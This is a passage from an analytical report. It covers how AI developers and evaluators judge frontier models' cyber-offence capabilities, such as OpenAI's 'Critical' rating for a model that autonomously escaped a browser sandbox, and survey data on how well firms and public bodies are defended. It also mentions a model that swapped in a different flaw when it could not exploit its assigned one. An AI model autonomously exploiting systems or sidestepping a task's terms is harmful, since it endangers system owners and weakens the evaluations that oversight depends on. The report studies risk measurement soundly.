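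OpenAI applies this reasoning to its own network. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test called Sandbox Bench, with 22 challenges modelled on software in the company's internal systems. GPT-6 Astra broke into 10 of the targets and GPT-5.6 Sol into one. OpenAI says its security doesn't depend on these components, since further layers, such as hardened virtual machines, contain some of them. The damage to an organisation from a compromised product therefore depends on the other defences around it.

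OpenAI's Critical threshold covers both kinds of target. A model meets it by either finding and exploiting unknown flaws, without human help, in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or carrying out complete, novel attacks on "hardened targets". A "critical system" could be a browser or a power company's control network, but OpenAI explains the risk in terms of exploits for ["all software"], which suggests that the term includes ordinary products.

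### The evidence for the Critical designation

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reports that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. OpenAI paused internal Astra work that didn't yet meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model met the Critical threshold.

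The most relevant evidence came from two long attacks on real software. OpenAI's experts supervised them for safety and checked the results, but could not give Astra ideas or steer its research. The model received a goal, the target's source code, working copies of the software and ordinary research tools. It also had web access and could run up to 64 subagents to work on parts of a task.

In the browser test, Astra took 29 hours to find several unknown flaws and combine them into an exploit that escaped the sandbox. The experts then discovered that the test copy lacked some of the protections in the official stable release, so they asked Astra to adapt its exploit to that release. It succeeded after another 12 hours. If a user's browser opened a file containing the exploit, the attacker could run commands on the user's computer.

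In the operating-system test, Astra took 12 hours to find unknown flaws in a hardened configuration and write an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a chain of several flaws, while the company's system card describes an exploit that used one.

Benchmark results supported the designation but are harder to interpret. ExploitBench tests whether models can exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI suspects that some of the flaws were in its training data. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after the model's training data ended. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and it also found and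 used two previously unreported flaws. The system card uses "hardened" for both the engine in ExploitBench, which is tested without a complete browser, and the full browser with its sandbox, which is a considerably harder target.

The two expert-led attacks are good evidence for the exploit condition if browsers and operating systems count as critical systems. Two products may not count as "many", though Irregular's tests add successful attacks on phones and databases. OpenAI doesn't state how many would be enough or which of the two conditions Astra met. Its summary, that Astra can exploit flaws across "many well-protected systems", closely follows the exploit condition. Neither expert-led attack involved an organisation's network, so they are weak evidence for the attack condition.

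### Which verdicts conflict?

The system card that describes OpenAI's success against a hardened browser also reports that Irregular found Astra made no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". Both evaluators tested products here, so the difference between testing products and testing a network can't reconcile their findings.

Whether the statements conflict depends on what Irregular means by "fully hardened". If it includes an official browser release with its sandbox switched on, then OpenAI saw Astra do something that Irregular did not see. Irregular's sentence would still be true of its own tests, but anyone who relied on it would underestimate the model. Differences in the set-up might explain the gap, because OpenAI gave Astra source code, web access and many subagents, while Irregular's tests had no public internet access. The term may instead refer to something stricter, such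 as the seven Elite challenges that neither model solved, in which case the statements are consistent. The system card mentions the Elite challenges in the same sentence, which slightly favours the stricter meaning, but Irregular doesn't define the term.

AISI's verdict is about a network, so it doesn't contradict the other two. It also adds evidence on the attack condition, which OpenAI's product tests barely addressed. AISI published it three months after the designation, so OpenAI could not have relied on it in its September announcement.

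Zero Energy meets parts of that condition. AISI gave the models only an objective, and they devised new techniques, drawing on protocol analysis, operating-system internals and cryptography. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges. It fits "novel strategies" and a "high level desired goal" fairly well. But the attack wasn't end-to-end, because the models could reach internal services from the start. A real attacker would still have to gain initial access and, as AISI said in a passage that Mathur quotes, "avoid or outpace" any security team. The network was a hardened target only as the hardened tier defines the term.

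The Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare reports in *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* that the models' behaviour supports OpenAI's view that they meet the Critical threshold. It is unclear whether that judgement is AISI's or the journalist's. Either way, the result strengthens the case for Critical, but it doesn't show that Astra could defeat a staffed network. The NCSC warns that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. That warning is compatible with the case for Critical because OpenAI's threshold doesn't require success against every hardened organisation.

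The same result would be weaker evidence under Meta's wording. Zero Energy's software was out of date, so the network was not "fully patched", and the models' starting position makes it hard to call the compromise end-to-end. A test that gives evidence of meeting OpenAI's highest threshold might therefore not satisfy Meta's Cyber 1, even though Meta's examples describe only a basic defence.

### Should developers define “hardened”?

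A good argument for letting experts decide what "hardened" means is that security practice changes. If a developer had defined a hardened target in 2025 as one patched within 14 days, that standard would now be weak, because the NCSC advises fixing flaws in exposed systems within hours. Updating a definition also causes problems, as the changes to the Essential Eight's levels showed.

A fixed definition could also narrow the testing. If a developer knows which network decides the result, it may test little else. A model could then fail on that network for an incidental reason and still be dangerous elsewhere. OpenAI instead makes a "holistic judgment" from all the evidence. The Frontier Model Forum also favours combining several kinds of evidence, although it concedes that nobody yet knows which combination is enough. Judgement was useful in the browser test, where the experts noticed the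 missing protections and reran the attack on the public release. It also allowed OpenAI to tighten its controls in August, before it had established that Astra was Critical.

Zero Energy provides some independent support for where OpenAI set the boundary between High and Critical. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High and GPT-6 Astra Critical, and Zero Energy later found a clear difference between the same two models. However, testing one pair of models on one network can't show that OpenAI's judgement is reliable.

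The case for defining "hardened" is that outsiders can't compare or check verdicts without a definition. The three verdicts on Astra are already hard to compare. Checking matters because developers judge their own products, and a stricter reading of "hardened" lets them avoid a costly pause. The risk is greatest when a company decides that a model is *below* a threshold. Readers then need to know which target the model failed to break, because failure against a staffed bank is much weaker reassurance than failure against an unmonitored firm.

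Readers disagreed about OpenAI's thresholds from the start. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, called the High threshold vague and said that Critical sounded "extremely high". Less than 17 months later, OpenAI announced that a model had reached Critical. Models had improved quickly, but OpenAI may also have interpreted "many hardened" systems less strictly than the commentator did. Without a definition of "hardened", nobody outside the company can tell how much each factor contributed.

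The case for defining "hardened" is stronger, but the definition doesn't have to be permanent. A developer could keep the general wording in its framework and, with each decision, publish a dated description of the targets it used, covering their versions, patch dates, protections and whether anyone was monitoring them. Experts could still weigh the evidence and change the targets as defensive practice changed, and outsiders could see what the experts had considered.

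Publishing everything immediately would sometimes be unsafe. OpenAI withheld the names and detailed configurations of the products that Astra broke because many users may not yet have the fixes. That is a good reason for delay, but OpenAI could give the details to a body such as AISI in the meantime and publish them once the fixes were widely installed.

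## How well defended are businesses of different sizes?

About 24% of UK businesses with employees say they have controls in all five areas of Cyber Essentials, the certificate closest to the basic tier. The share is roughly 23% among firms with fewer than 50 employees and 70% among those with 250 or more. Official surveys contain much less information about the hardened and staffed tiers that developers' thresholds seem to assume, and they don't record whether anyone would respond to an alert overnight.

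### The official surveys

The most detailed source is the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The pollster Ipsos surveyed a random sample of 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025, nearly all by telephone, and asked to speak to the senior person most responsible for cyber security. The sample contained 1,154 micro businesses (1 to 9 employees), 507 small ones (10 to 49), 296 medium ones (50 to 249) and 155 large ones (250 or more). Ipsos oversampled medium and large firms, then weighted the answers to match the real mix of businesses.

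The survey excludes sole traders, firms with no IT or online presence, and public bodies other than schools, colleges and universities. DSIT reports the results for those educational institutions separately. Ipsos was still conducting the next survey in 2026, according to *Cyber security breaches survey*, a notice from DCMS, which now runs the survey.

In a 2024 survey by Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, 93% of EU businesses reported using at least one security measure, according to EU Reporter's *93% of EU businesses apply ICT security measures* (2024). The most common were strong passwords (84%), backups in a separate location (79%) and control over who and what can join the network (65%). These answers don't distinguish the tiers, because the accounting firm and the bank from the first section could both truthfully report all three.

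Some of Eurostat's other questions are more useful. AllThatStats, a database that republishes official statistics, lists one on "maintaining log files for analysis after security incidents" and another on combining at least two ways of proving a user's identity. But a firm can keep log files for years without anyone reading them. Eurostat's table on security incidents also leaves out farming, mining and finance, according to AllThatStats' *Security incidents and consequences by size class of enterprise*, so it would not include the bank.

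Spain's national statistics institute, INE, asks firms a more direct question, whether they have a security monitoring system, and publishes the answers by firm size. Its figures cover firms with at least 10 employees.

Statistics Canada's *Impact of cybercrime on Canadian businesses, 2023* (2024) draws on a survey of security measures and incidents that the agency has run since 2017. It reports that businesses spent twice as much recovering from incidents in 2023 as in 2021. The survey's figures on spending by business size are more useful here because they suggest which firms could afford a security team.

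### Coverage by size

Each row of the table covers one question in one country, and the numbers are percentages of firms. "About" marks an estimate derived from DSIT's total for all businesses, and "joint" marks a single estimate for micro and small firms together.

| Measure | Country | Micro | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring: security monitoring tools, or "any monitoring of user activity" | UK | About 47, joint | About 47, joint | 80 | 91 |
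| Monitoring: a security monitoring system | Spain | – | 34 | 60 | 80 |
| Logs: log files kept to analyse security incidents | Spain | – | 49 | 67 | 83 |
| Patching: "a policy to apply software security updates within 14 days" | UK | About 33, joint | About 33, joint | 56 | 73 |
| Second login factor: "any requirement" for one on the network or applications | UK | 43 | About 61 | 79 | 90 |
| Response: a formal incident response plan | UK | 21 | About 39 | 57 | 76 |
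| Outsourcing: "an outsourced provider that manages your cyber security" | UK | 44 | 64 | 70 | 42 |
| Controls in all five Cyber Essentials areas | UK | About 23, joint | About 23, joint | 51 | 70 |

The estimates use the size mix in DSIT's technical report, where 81% of businesses with employees are micro and 16% are small, which leaves about 3% for medium and large together. For the second login factor, DSIT gives 47% for all businesses and 43% for micro ones, and the medium and large figures average about 81%. If *s* is the figure for small firms, then

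47 = 0.81 × 43 + 0.16 × *s* + 0.03 × 81

and *s* is about 61. Rounding in the published numbers could move this result by around six points either way. As a check, the same calculation gives 65% for outsourcing among small firms, and DSIT's published figure is 64%.

The large-firm column is also uncertain. With 155 firms in the sample, a figure of 76% has a margin of error of about seven points, even before allowing for the weighting. For Spain, a second INE table shows 84% of large firms using monitoring systems instead of 80%, and 36% of all firms keeping log files instead of the 52% in the table used for the log row. A change of year or questionnaire could explain these gaps, so small differences between the Spanish rows mean little.

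Most measures become more common as firms grow, but outsourcing peaks among medium firms. DSIT suggests that large firms may rely on their own experts. A firm without a provider could therefore have nobody handling security or have its own SOC, so the outsourcing row isn't enough to assign it to a tier. Having a provider isn't enough to determine a firm's tier either. Among micro firms, 44% have a provider and only 21% have a response plan, so at least 23% have a provider but no formal plan of their own.

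The figures can also change quickly. The share of micro firms that require a second login factor rose from 35% to 43% in a year, while the share of small firms with a business continuity plan that covers cyber security fell from 53% to 44%. An estimate of how many firms are in each tier therefore needs a date, as a maturity level does.

### From answers to tiers

Taken at face value, the UK answers limit how many firms each tier could contain.

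| | Micro and small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmonitored | 20–67% | 0–44% | 0–27% |
| Basic or better | Up to 23% | Up to 51% | Up to 70% |
| Staffed | 0–23% | 0–51% | 0–70% |

About 67% of micro and small firms have no 14-day patching policy, and about 53% report no monitoring. These shares add up to 120%, so at least 20% of these firms must lack both, which puts them in the unmonitored tier. The share in that tier could be as high as 67%, because firms that report monitoring may own a tool whose alerts nobody reads. Among medium and large firms, the two shares add up to less than 100%, so the share in the unmonitored tier could be as low as zero.

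The ranges for the three rows don't add up to 100% because the staffed firms are also counted in "basic or better", and some firms fit no tier, such as one that patches slowly but watches its alerts.

The patching answers need the most interpretation. Ipsos asked about a policy, and a 12-person firm whose laptops install updates automatically may have no policy and still meet the deadline. The wording of the question also makes a great difference. In 2019, 87% of EU businesses told Eurostat that they kept their software up to date, according to Financial Mirror, while only 34% of UK businesses claimed a 14-day policy in 2025. The countries and years differ too, but "up to date" is surely easier to claim than a deadline. If many firms without a policy patch promptly, the unmonitored share of micro and small firms could be well below 20%, and the basic tier's share could be above 23%.

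The hardened tier has no row because no survey question identifies it. The closest question is about "security controls on company-owned devices", which 61% of all businesses and 91% of large ones say they have. A firm could say yes because its laptops follow a written secure configuration and run EDR that blocks attacks, or because its only control is a screen lock after five minutes. So an assessor has to guess how many of the firms with basic controls are also hardened.

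The upper limits for the staffed tier rest on the assumption that a firm with a round-the-clock team would also have the basic controls. Many firms have those controls but no team, so the true shares are probably far lower. The lower limits are zero because even a firm that says it has monitoring tools, a provider and a response plan may have nobody on duty at night.

Costs help narrow the range. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty throughout takes more than four full-time employees, or at least five allowing for holidays and illness. According to Statistics Canada data for 2019 and 2021, small businesses spent an average of $10,000 to $19,000 a year on preventing and detecting incidents, medium ones $68,000 to $83,000, and large ones $667,000 to about $1 million. If an analyst costs $100,000 a year, the average small or medium firm could not afford one, while the average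 large firm could pay five and have money left for tools. Some firms spend far more than average, but almost every small firm in the staffed tier probably buys the service from a contractor.

Some UK firms do buy round-the-clock monitoring. In DSIT's follow-up interviews, organisations with small teams valued having a provider that could monitor or act outside working hours. DSIT held only 44 interviews, some of them with charities and educational institutions, and didn't intend them to be representative, so they can't show how common such contracts are. Even a low rate would matter because the UK has so many small firms. If 1% of micro and small businesses had round-the-clock monitoring, that would be nearly 14,000 firms, about a third of the number of medium and large businesses combined.

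An assessor who needs one number for the staffed share must therefore choose it by judgement, and should show how the conclusion changes at both ends of the range. Researchers could reduce the guesswork by also asking survey respondents who sees a security alert on a Sunday night and whether that person may disconnect a machine without consulting anyone else.

### Firms, employees and turnover

DSIT's technical report uses an official count of 1,417,730 UK businesses with employees. Its percentages imply that about 1.15 million of these are micro firms (fewer than 10 employees), 227,000 are small and 43,000 are medium or large. Because about four in five businesses are micro firms, DSIT's figures for "all businesses" mostly describe them.

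A randomly chosen employee is much more likely to work for a large firm. The example below uses DSIT's shares for micro and small firms, but the split between medium and large firms and the average staff numbers are hypothetical.

| Size | Firms | Average staff | Employees | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | 810 | 3 | 2,430 | 19% |
| Small | 160 | 20 | 3,200 | 24% |
| Medium | 25 | 100 | 2,500 | 19% |
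| Large | 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 38% |
| Total | 1,000 | 13 | 13,130 | 100% |

In this example, five firms in a thousand are large, and they employ 38% of the workforce. That share depends heavily on their average size. It would be 24% if they averaged 500 staff and 55% if they averaged 2,000. An assessor should replace these assumptions with official employment figures for the country in question.

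Turnover can be more concentrated than employment. If every employee brought in the same revenue, the five large firms would have 38% of turnover, the same as their share of employees. If each of their employees brought in one and a half times as much as employees of other firms, their share of turnover would be 48%.

Counting employees instead of firms can considerably change how well defended businesses appear. DSIT found that 25% of businesses have a formal incident response plan. In the example, these firms employ 53% of the workforce, assuming that within each size band, firms with and without a plan have the same average number of staff. The 25% figure is relevant to an attacker who tries firms indiscriminately, while the 53% figure is closer to what a policymaker needs to estimate how many jobs depend on an employer that has prepared for an attack.

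The count of firms leaves out sole traders. Many of them have no network beyond a laptop and a few online accounts, so the tiers describe them poorly.

### Biases in the answers

Survey estimates of how well businesses are defended can depend heavily on which firms respond. In June and July 2026, the Canadian Internet Registration Authority, which manages Canada's .ca web addresses, surveyed 503 people who make cyber security decisions. According to CityNews' *Canadian firms say cybersecurity budgets falling short as attacks grow* (2026), 87% had a response plan. The figure is 25% for UK businesses overall and 76% for large ones. Canadian firms may be better prepared, but the sampling probably explains much of the gap. The Canadian survey was online and did not use a random sample, and most respondents' organisations had IT budgets of at least $50,000.

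Random sampling reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Only 13% of eligible UK businesses took part, by DSIT's adjusted measure, down from 27% in the 2020 survey. DSIT expects the fall to have a negligible effect on reliability, but acknowledges that firms that have suffered serious incidents may be less willing to take part, and that participants may give answers that make them look good. Confidentiality should reduce that temptation, though managers may still hesitate to admit weaknesses such as unchecked backups to an interviewer.

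Certification gives a rough idea of how many of these defences have been verified. While 24% of businesses report controls in all five Cyber Essentials areas, 5% say they hold the certificate and 2% say they hold Cyber Essentials Plus, which adds an external technical assessment. Among large firms, the shares are 70%, 35% and 12%. Most of the reported defences are therefore known only from respondents' own answers, and whether they would stop an intruder is a separate question. The gap doesn't prove that firms exaggerate, because certification is voluntary and takes time and money.

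"Monitoring" is the easiest answer to misread. DSIT counts a firm as monitoring if it used security monitoring tools in the past year or does "any monitoring of user activity". An employer that checks which websites its staff visit could qualify, as could a firm that tried an intrusion-detection product for a month. Across all businesses, 32% used the tools, 33% monitored users and 48% did at least one, so about 17% did both. That 17% is a more cautious estimate of how many have any useful monitoring, but it doesn't show whether anyone reads the alerts. DSIT's summary gives 30% for user monitoring instead of 33%, which would lower the estimate to 14%.

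Only 3% of the micro businesses put forward someone in an IT role to answer the survey. The respondent was usually the owner, the chief executive or another senior manager. Across businesses of all sizes, 22% of respondents didn't know whether their firm had cyber insurance, and 18% didn't know whether it held a security certificate.

Owners may not know what their IT provider does, which can bias their survey answers in either direction. One owner may say that the firm has no patching policy when the provider installs every update overnight. Another may assume that the provider watches for intruders when the contract covers only broken laptops and new accounts. Providers would know what they do for each customer, so surveying them could correct both mistakes. They could also report how many customers pay for monitoring at night, since customers may not know whether they have it.

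## How well defended are governments and critical services?

Not all government networks belong in the staffed tier, and the evidence suggests that some of the most important ones may not. Between April 2023 and July 2024, independent assessors reviewed 58 IT systems that UK departments considered critical. The results showed weak monitoring and response planning across government. There is much less evidence about town councils, hospitals and water utilities, and the least about classified networks.

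These gaps affect how readers should interpret AI risk thresholds. OpenAI's Critical threshold refers to "hardened real-world critical systems", but a country's critical systems may not be hardened.

### What reviewers found in UK departments

Until 2023, the UK government relied on departments to rate their own security. From their answers, it estimated that 25% of government organisations met its minimum standards in 2022, according to the National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025). The Cabinet Office then introduced GovAssure, which checks critical IT systems against the National Cyber Security Centre's Cyber Assessment Framework.

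A department first describes its mission, the threats it faces and the services it must keep running. It lists the IT systems behind those services, chooses which ones to assess, and agrees with the Cabinet Office whether each should meet a "baseline" or an "enhanced" set of outcomes. The department then rates the chosen systems and gathers evidence. An independent assessor reviews the ratings and evidence and recommends improvements.

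In the first year, 35 organisations rated 72 systems, and assessors reviewed 58 of them. Several basic controls had low maturity across departments, including protective monitoring, response planning and asset management (knowing what machines and software the department has). The National Audit Office also reports that departments had largely overestimated their own resilience, especially those with the weakest defences.

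That is direct evidence of a bias that the business surveys only suggested. It isn't enough to correct those surveys, because the National Audit Office doesn't give the size of the overestimate, and a department reporting on itself to the Cabinet Office has different motives from a shop owner answering a telephone poll.

A system with weak monitoring is unlikely to be in the staffed tier, but it could be in any of the three lower tiers, because the department might check its logs every morning or never. The National Audit Office doesn't say how many of the 58 systems fell short on monitoring, so an assessor can't work out from its results what share of systems belongs in each tier.

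The results probably overstate how well defended the government is as a whole. The Cabinet Office believes the 72 systems are a small proportion of all critical ones, and departments chose them for their importance, which should also have made them priorities for protection. GovAssure also leaves out the oldest systems, which are likely to be in a worse state.

Staff shortages are another reason to doubt that many departments have reached the staffed tier. In 2023–24, one in three cyber security roles in central government was vacant or filled by temporary staff, and several departments had more than half their security posts vacant. A ten-person team with half its posts vacant could keep one person on duty around the clock only if the remaining five did nothing else. However, some departments may buy monitoring from a contractor, and a temporary analyst can watch alerts as well as a permanent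 one.

The UK government had aimed for its critical functions to be "significantly hardened" by 2025, but the National Audit Office concluded that it would miss this target. A year later, the *Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026) called the cyber risk to the public sector "critically high" and gave up the 2030 deadline for making every public body resilient to known flaws and attack methods. The plan creates a central Government Cyber Unit with more than £210 million, but the unit is due to spend until April 2027 building its basic functions, so the audit findings are unlikely to be badly out of date.

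Michael Brunton-Spall, the government's deputy chief information security officer, told the House of Lords National Resilience Committee in April 2026 that two years of GovAssure results had shown widespread weakness in the same three controls. Witnesses had not yet had a chance to correct the transcript, *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026).

In the same session, Brunton-Spall noted that the network Claude Mythos Preview had taken over in AISI's test was "deliberately vulnerable". He was right, but one of the network's weaknesses was that nobody was monitoring it, and he had just told the committee that government departments' monitoring was immature. He added that the model did not seem to find new openings in well-secured networks. Newer models have since beaten Zero Energy, a network with no planted route.

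The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026), published in November, says that the government "appears complacent" and that the UK is underprepared for potentially catastrophic risks. The committee also wants cyber security regulation to cover more organisations, and regulators to have enough resources to enforce it (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). These are informed judgements about national preparedness, which in this inquiry also included food, medicines and power cuts, and they don't measure how well any network is defended.

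Opinion polls are even weaker evidence. *Government slammed for ‘complacent’ cyber resilience stance* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the security company NCC Group found 47% of MPs thought the UK was unprepared for a major attack on critical infrastructure, but few MPs are in a position to know whether, for example, a power company reads its security alerts.

### What US and Australian ratings measure

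In the United States, the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) requires an annual independent evaluation of each federal agency's security. The agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog, carries it out or hires an outside auditor. Evaluators use a common set of questions and rate the answers on five levels. CISA's *FY 2025 IG FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025) lists the questions for fiscal year 2025.

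| Level | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ad hoc | The agency has no formal policy and handles problems as they arise. |
| 2 | Defined | It has written policies but doesn't apply them consistently. |
| 3 | Consistently implemented | It applies its policies but has few measures of whether they work. |
| 4 | Managed and measurable | It collects and uses such measures. |
| 5 | Optimized | It keeps improving its practices as threats and technology change. |

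An agency normally has to reach Level 4 to count as "effective". The step from Level 3 to Level 4 mostly concerns measurement, so an agency could have defenses such as a round-the-clock SOC and still be rated "not effective" because it doesn't track how well they perform.

Ratings for fiscal year 2025 varied widely. The EPA Office of Inspector General (2026) rated the Environmental Protection Agency at Level 4 overall and on 19 of the 25 metrics. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) was "Not Effective" for the sixth year in a row, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Department of Health and Human Services Compliance*. HHS fell short of Level 4 in all six functions of the NIST framework, including Detect and Respond. Its core metrics averaged Level 3, while its supplemental metrics were at Level 1.

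A single overall rating can mislead. FedScoop reports that the Small Business Administration fell below the federal baseline in nine of ten areas but earned the highest rating, Level 5, for incident response. The agency may resemble the firm in the first section that had badly configured servers but bought constant monitoring. An assessor who knew only the agency's overall rating would expect it to react slowly to an intruder, and could well be wrong.

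Ratings can also be out of date by the time they are published. MeriTalk's *Audit Faults VA FISMA Compliance but Agency Disagrees* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs disputed its poor result, saying the auditors did "not fully reflect the current state" of its security. The department has an interest in saying this, but the complaint is plausible. The Environmental Protection Agency's rating, for example, came out in July 2026 and covers a fiscal year that ended in September 2025.

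Totals for the whole government are older. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, counted 18 of 23 major civilian agencies as "not effective" in 2021 and 15 of 23 in 2022, according to FEDweek's *GAO Calls FISMA Implementation ‘Mostly Ineffective’*. The fall from 78% to 65% suggests some progress but doesn't show how many agencies would pass now. Agencies and inspectors general also told GAO that some of the metrics were not useful. GAO recommended changes to take better account of risk, workforce problems and an agency's size, ExecutiveGov reports.

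Australia's scale comes closer to measuring technical defence. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Progress ongoing to improve the Australian Government's cyber resilience* encourages federal bodies to reach at least Level Two of the Essential Eight, which is meant to protect against attackers willing to spend some time on a target. It also urges them to prioritise effective logging and to test their incident response plans regularly. This advice suggests that most of these bodies lack a staffed SOC, but it doesn't give a number.

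American states, counties and cities can take part in the Nationwide Cybersecurity Review, an annual self-assessment questionnaire about their security. Because the scores are self-reported, they probably share the bias that GovAssure exposed in UK central government. The bias could be worse in a small county, where the person filling in the form may be the only one who knows anything about the network.

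### Hospitals and water utilities

The two American inspectors general rated only their agencies' own security programmes. HHS oversees much of the health system and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates drinking water, but HHS's "Not Effective" rating and the EPA's Level 4 rating don't show how well hospitals or water utilities are defended.

Organisations in these sectors also vary widely. A large hospital group may have its own SOC, while a rural water utility with eight employees may depend on the same kind of local IT contractor as the accounting firm. The business figures by size are probably a better first guess for that utility than any rating of a federal agency. They are still only a guess, because a utility may face extra security rules and run equipment that an accounting firm doesn't have.

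In the UK, lead departments are responsible for the resilience of the bodies in their sectors, as the Department of Health and Social Care is for hospitals. But according to the National Audit Office, the Cabinet Office's security group reported in April 2024 that it had no clear view of resilience across the wider public sector. Many lead departments had said that they lacked the money, staff and oversight arrangements to find out. An assessor who assumes that hospitals are in the staffed tier is therefore claiming to know more about their resilience than the central government did in 2024.

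An attack on a supplier may prevent a hospital from treating some patients, whatever the hospital's own tier. In June 2024, criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that ran pathology services for hospitals in south-east London. Two hospital trusts had to postpone 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, mainly because they could no longer get normal blood-testing services. A SOC at either trust could have done little to prevent this, because the attack was on the supplier. An assessment of harm to hospitals should assign important suppliers their own tiers.

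### Legacy systems and industrial equipment

Some systems can't meet the basic tier however carefully their owners work. Legacy systems are old hardware or software still in use, often after the maker has stopped issuing patches. Without new patches, owners can't meet a 14-day patching deadline. Many legacy systems also can't run modern access controls or security software.

UK departments reported at least 228 legacy systems in March 2024 and rated 63 of them red, meaning operational and security problems were both likely and serious. By January 2025 the count had risen to 319, about a quarter of them red, according to Civil Service World's *Departments have underestimated threat posed by cyberattacks, MPs warn*. The rise may be due more to better counting than to faster ageing, since the first count relied on reports from 27 departments, which might have missed some systems. The UK government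 estimates that 28% of its technology is legacy.

Departments gave the worst cases priority. They had fully funded plans to deal with 49 of the 63 red systems, but lacked them for 106 of the other 165. The evidence is least reliable for the systems that are hardest to defend. Departments assign the red ratings themselves, and the ratings cover more than security and lack detail. GovAssure doesn't check them, because many of its recommended controls can't be applied to legacy systems.

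The remaining defence is to isolate the legacy system. If it can exchange data with only one other machine, an intruder has to control that machine first. Without such barriers, one old system can weaken a whole network. When a ransomware group attacked the British Library in October 2023, the library's old network design gave the intruders wider access than a modern one would have. Old software also slowed recovery, because some of it couldn't run on new servers or with modern security controls. The library was still rebuilding in January 2025.

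Industrial control equipment has similar problems even when it is fairly new. In a water treatment plant, for example, a small computer called a controller may switch pumps on and off and adjust the chlorine dose. Installing a patch means restarting the controller, and the operator can't stop the water supply each time the vendor releases one. The vendor may also have to confirm that the patch won't disturb the pumps. If the plant shuts down for maintenance once a year and patches arrive at random times, each patch waits six months on average, about 13 times the Cyber Essentials limit.

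Monitoring is difficult too. Many controllers have little spare memory and run specialised software, so ordinary EDR won't work on them. A scan that is harmless to an office laptop can crash an old controller. Some control protocols don't check who sent a command, so an intruder's command to stop a pump may look exactly like an operator's. The plant can instead copy its network traffic to a separate device that monitors it without interacting with the controllers. That works only if somebody knows what normal traffic looks like and reads the alerts.

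Responding to an attack is also more disruptive in a plant than in an office. The bank's analyst could disconnect a laptop within minutes and inconvenience one employee. Disconnecting a controller may stop the water supply, so sensible managers won't let a night-shift analyst do it without consulting an engineer. The delay gives the attacker more time, even in a plant with a staffed SOC. Some plants can reduce the problem by switching to manual control.

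Attacks in late 2026 showed that intruders can reach equipment of this kind. Kelly reports that hackers exploited flaws in refrigeration systems at European supermarkets and changed the temperature settings, spoiling food. British meat suppliers also said their fridges had warmed overnight, according to Pylas (2026), in *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*. The attackers targeted software that many supermarkets used, so victims with different office networks may have shared a weakness.

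An assessor should place an industrial operator's office network and control network in separate tiers. In AISI's Cooling Tower range, an attacker had to cross the office systems to reach the industrial ones, so the office defences mattered a great deal. A plant that lets a maintenance contractor connect directly to its controllers gives the attacker a route that bypasses the office defences.

### One label, several tiers

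Government systems can differ widely in how well they are defended. A defence ministry's classified network may have no internet connection and a large team monitoring it around the clock, while a town council's email may depend on two IT staff who work only office hours. Ransomware attacks on British councils have disabled social care systems and left staff unable to look up information about vulnerable people.

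GovAssure's baseline and enhanced targets reflect this variety, since they depend partly on how likely an attacker is to target the department and how much risk it will accept. An assessor who gives all government bodies one tier loses the distinction, and the error can be large. Suppose that an AI agent attacks ten public bodies once each. If all ten resemble the bank from the first section, where 3% of attempts succeed, the expected number of successes is 0.3. If six of them resemble the accounting firm, where 80% succeed, it is

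6 × 0.80 + 4 × 0.03 = 4.92

or about 16 times as many. The table gives the tiers that the public evidence allows for different kinds of body.

| Networks | Main public evidence | Tiers it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Critical systems in UK departments | Independent reviews of 58 systems | Staffed for some; any lower tier for those with weak monitoring |
| Legacy systems in UK departments | Departments' own risk ratings | Often below basic on patching; much depends on isolation |
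| US federal agencies | Yearly inspector-general ratings | Any, because the ratings mostly concern management |
| Councils, hospitals and small utilities | Incidents and self-assessments | Any, with size and budget as a rough guide |
| Industrial control networks | Known limits of the equipment | Usually lower than the same operator's office network |
| Classified and defence networks | Almost none | Any, though staffed is the most plausible guess |

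### What public data leave out

Public information is scarcest for the best-defended networks. The National Audit Office looked only at systems holding information at the "official" level, the lowest of the UK's security classifications. It also left out local government, so its findings cover neither the strongest nor the weakest parts of the public sector.

Secrecy makes it hard to test the belief that defence networks are well protected. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee reports more than 90,000 attempted attacks a year on the UK's defence system. This shows that defence is a frequent target, but not how well it is protected. An attempt could be anything from an automated scan to a months-long operation, and calculating a success rate for this tier would also require the number of attempts that succeeded.

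Audited bodies withhold details because a list of unprotected systems would help attackers. Published results therefore describe weaknesses across departments without naming the systems. Some departments have been reluctant to share information about incidents even with the rest of government.

News of an attack seldom gives enough detail to place the target in a tier. In November 2026, somebody tried to gain unauthorised access to the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays pensions and benefits to millions of people. The department took a range of services offline as a precaution. It detected the incident on a Thursday night, which might suggest monitoring outside office hours, but it didn't say who or what had noticed the intruder. IT Pro's *DWP cyber attack* and Pylas report the department's statements of 27 and 28 November, which did not describe its defences, so the attack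 can't be used to determine its tier.

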